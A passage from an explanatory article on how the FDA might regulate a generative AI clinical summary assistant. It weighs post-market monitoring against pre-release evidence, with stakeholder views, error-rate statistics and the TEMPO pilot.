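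Critics fear that the promised monitoring would be weak and leave patients bearing the risk. Robert Steinbrook of the consumer group Public Citizen asked the committee for strong monitoring and stricter approval, with some generative AI devices treated as class III from the start. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, welcomed the FDA's attention to monitoring but told MedTech Dive that standards are too loose and that vendors do not always keep their products working well.

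It is also unclear who would do the monitoring. A Google researcher told the committee that monitoring generated text needs human judgment, which is slow and costly on a large scale. Another speaker warned that heavy requirements could keep AI tools out of small and rural hospitals, and the American Hospital Association, quoted in 24x7, does not want monitoring to be "overly burdensome and resource-intensive". The device industry's lobby group AdvaMed, responding to an earlier FDA request about AI devices in general, opposed new monitoring rules and preferred existing quality systems. If the FDA gave companies lighter review without any new duty to monitor, it would get nothing in return.

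The agency can impose that duty. When it created a new device type for software that detects sepsis, it required manufacturers to have a plan for managing performance after release, according to RAPS. It could do the same for the assistant through a De Novo request. It has also said that data collected after release can settle remaining questions about a device's effectiveness, but Lenz has found it reluctant to act on this. That statement is also a weaker precedent for the assistant, because the bigger question there is safety.

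The weekly alarm also needs a baseline error rate from before release. If the manufacturer tested only 300 summaries and found six errors, the measured rate would be 2 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 4.3 per cent. If it is 4 per cent, the alarm will sound in 28 per cent of weeks although nothing has changed, and the hospital may raise the threshold to stop the false alarms. Collecting less evidence before release therefore also makes the monitoring less useful.

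Supporters would have to show that monitoring detects serious failures before they harm more patients than the omitted study would have protected. They would also have to show that somebody has the money to run the monitoring and the authority to switch the product off. They can probably show this for errors that are frequent, easy to notice and reversible, such as wrong follow-up dates. The 21-week wait makes it much harder to show for omitted allergies, so the manufacturer should test for those thoroughly before release.

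Critics would have to show that more evidence before release prevents enough harm to justify the delay. A study of 300 summaries cannot rule out a failure rate just under 1 per cent, but while patients wait for a good assistant, they keep getting summaries with the omissions that doctors make unaided. The FDA could test both arguments by comparing incidents and withdrawals among similar devices released with more and less evidence, but it has little to compare so far. In September 2026 a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the agency had not authorised any generative AI device, which conflicts with UpDoc's description of its own product. TEMPO, a new FDA pilot, may provide the first data, because it lets companies collect results from real use while exempt from premarket authorisation. One participant offers cognitive behavioural therapy over the phone with an AI voice.
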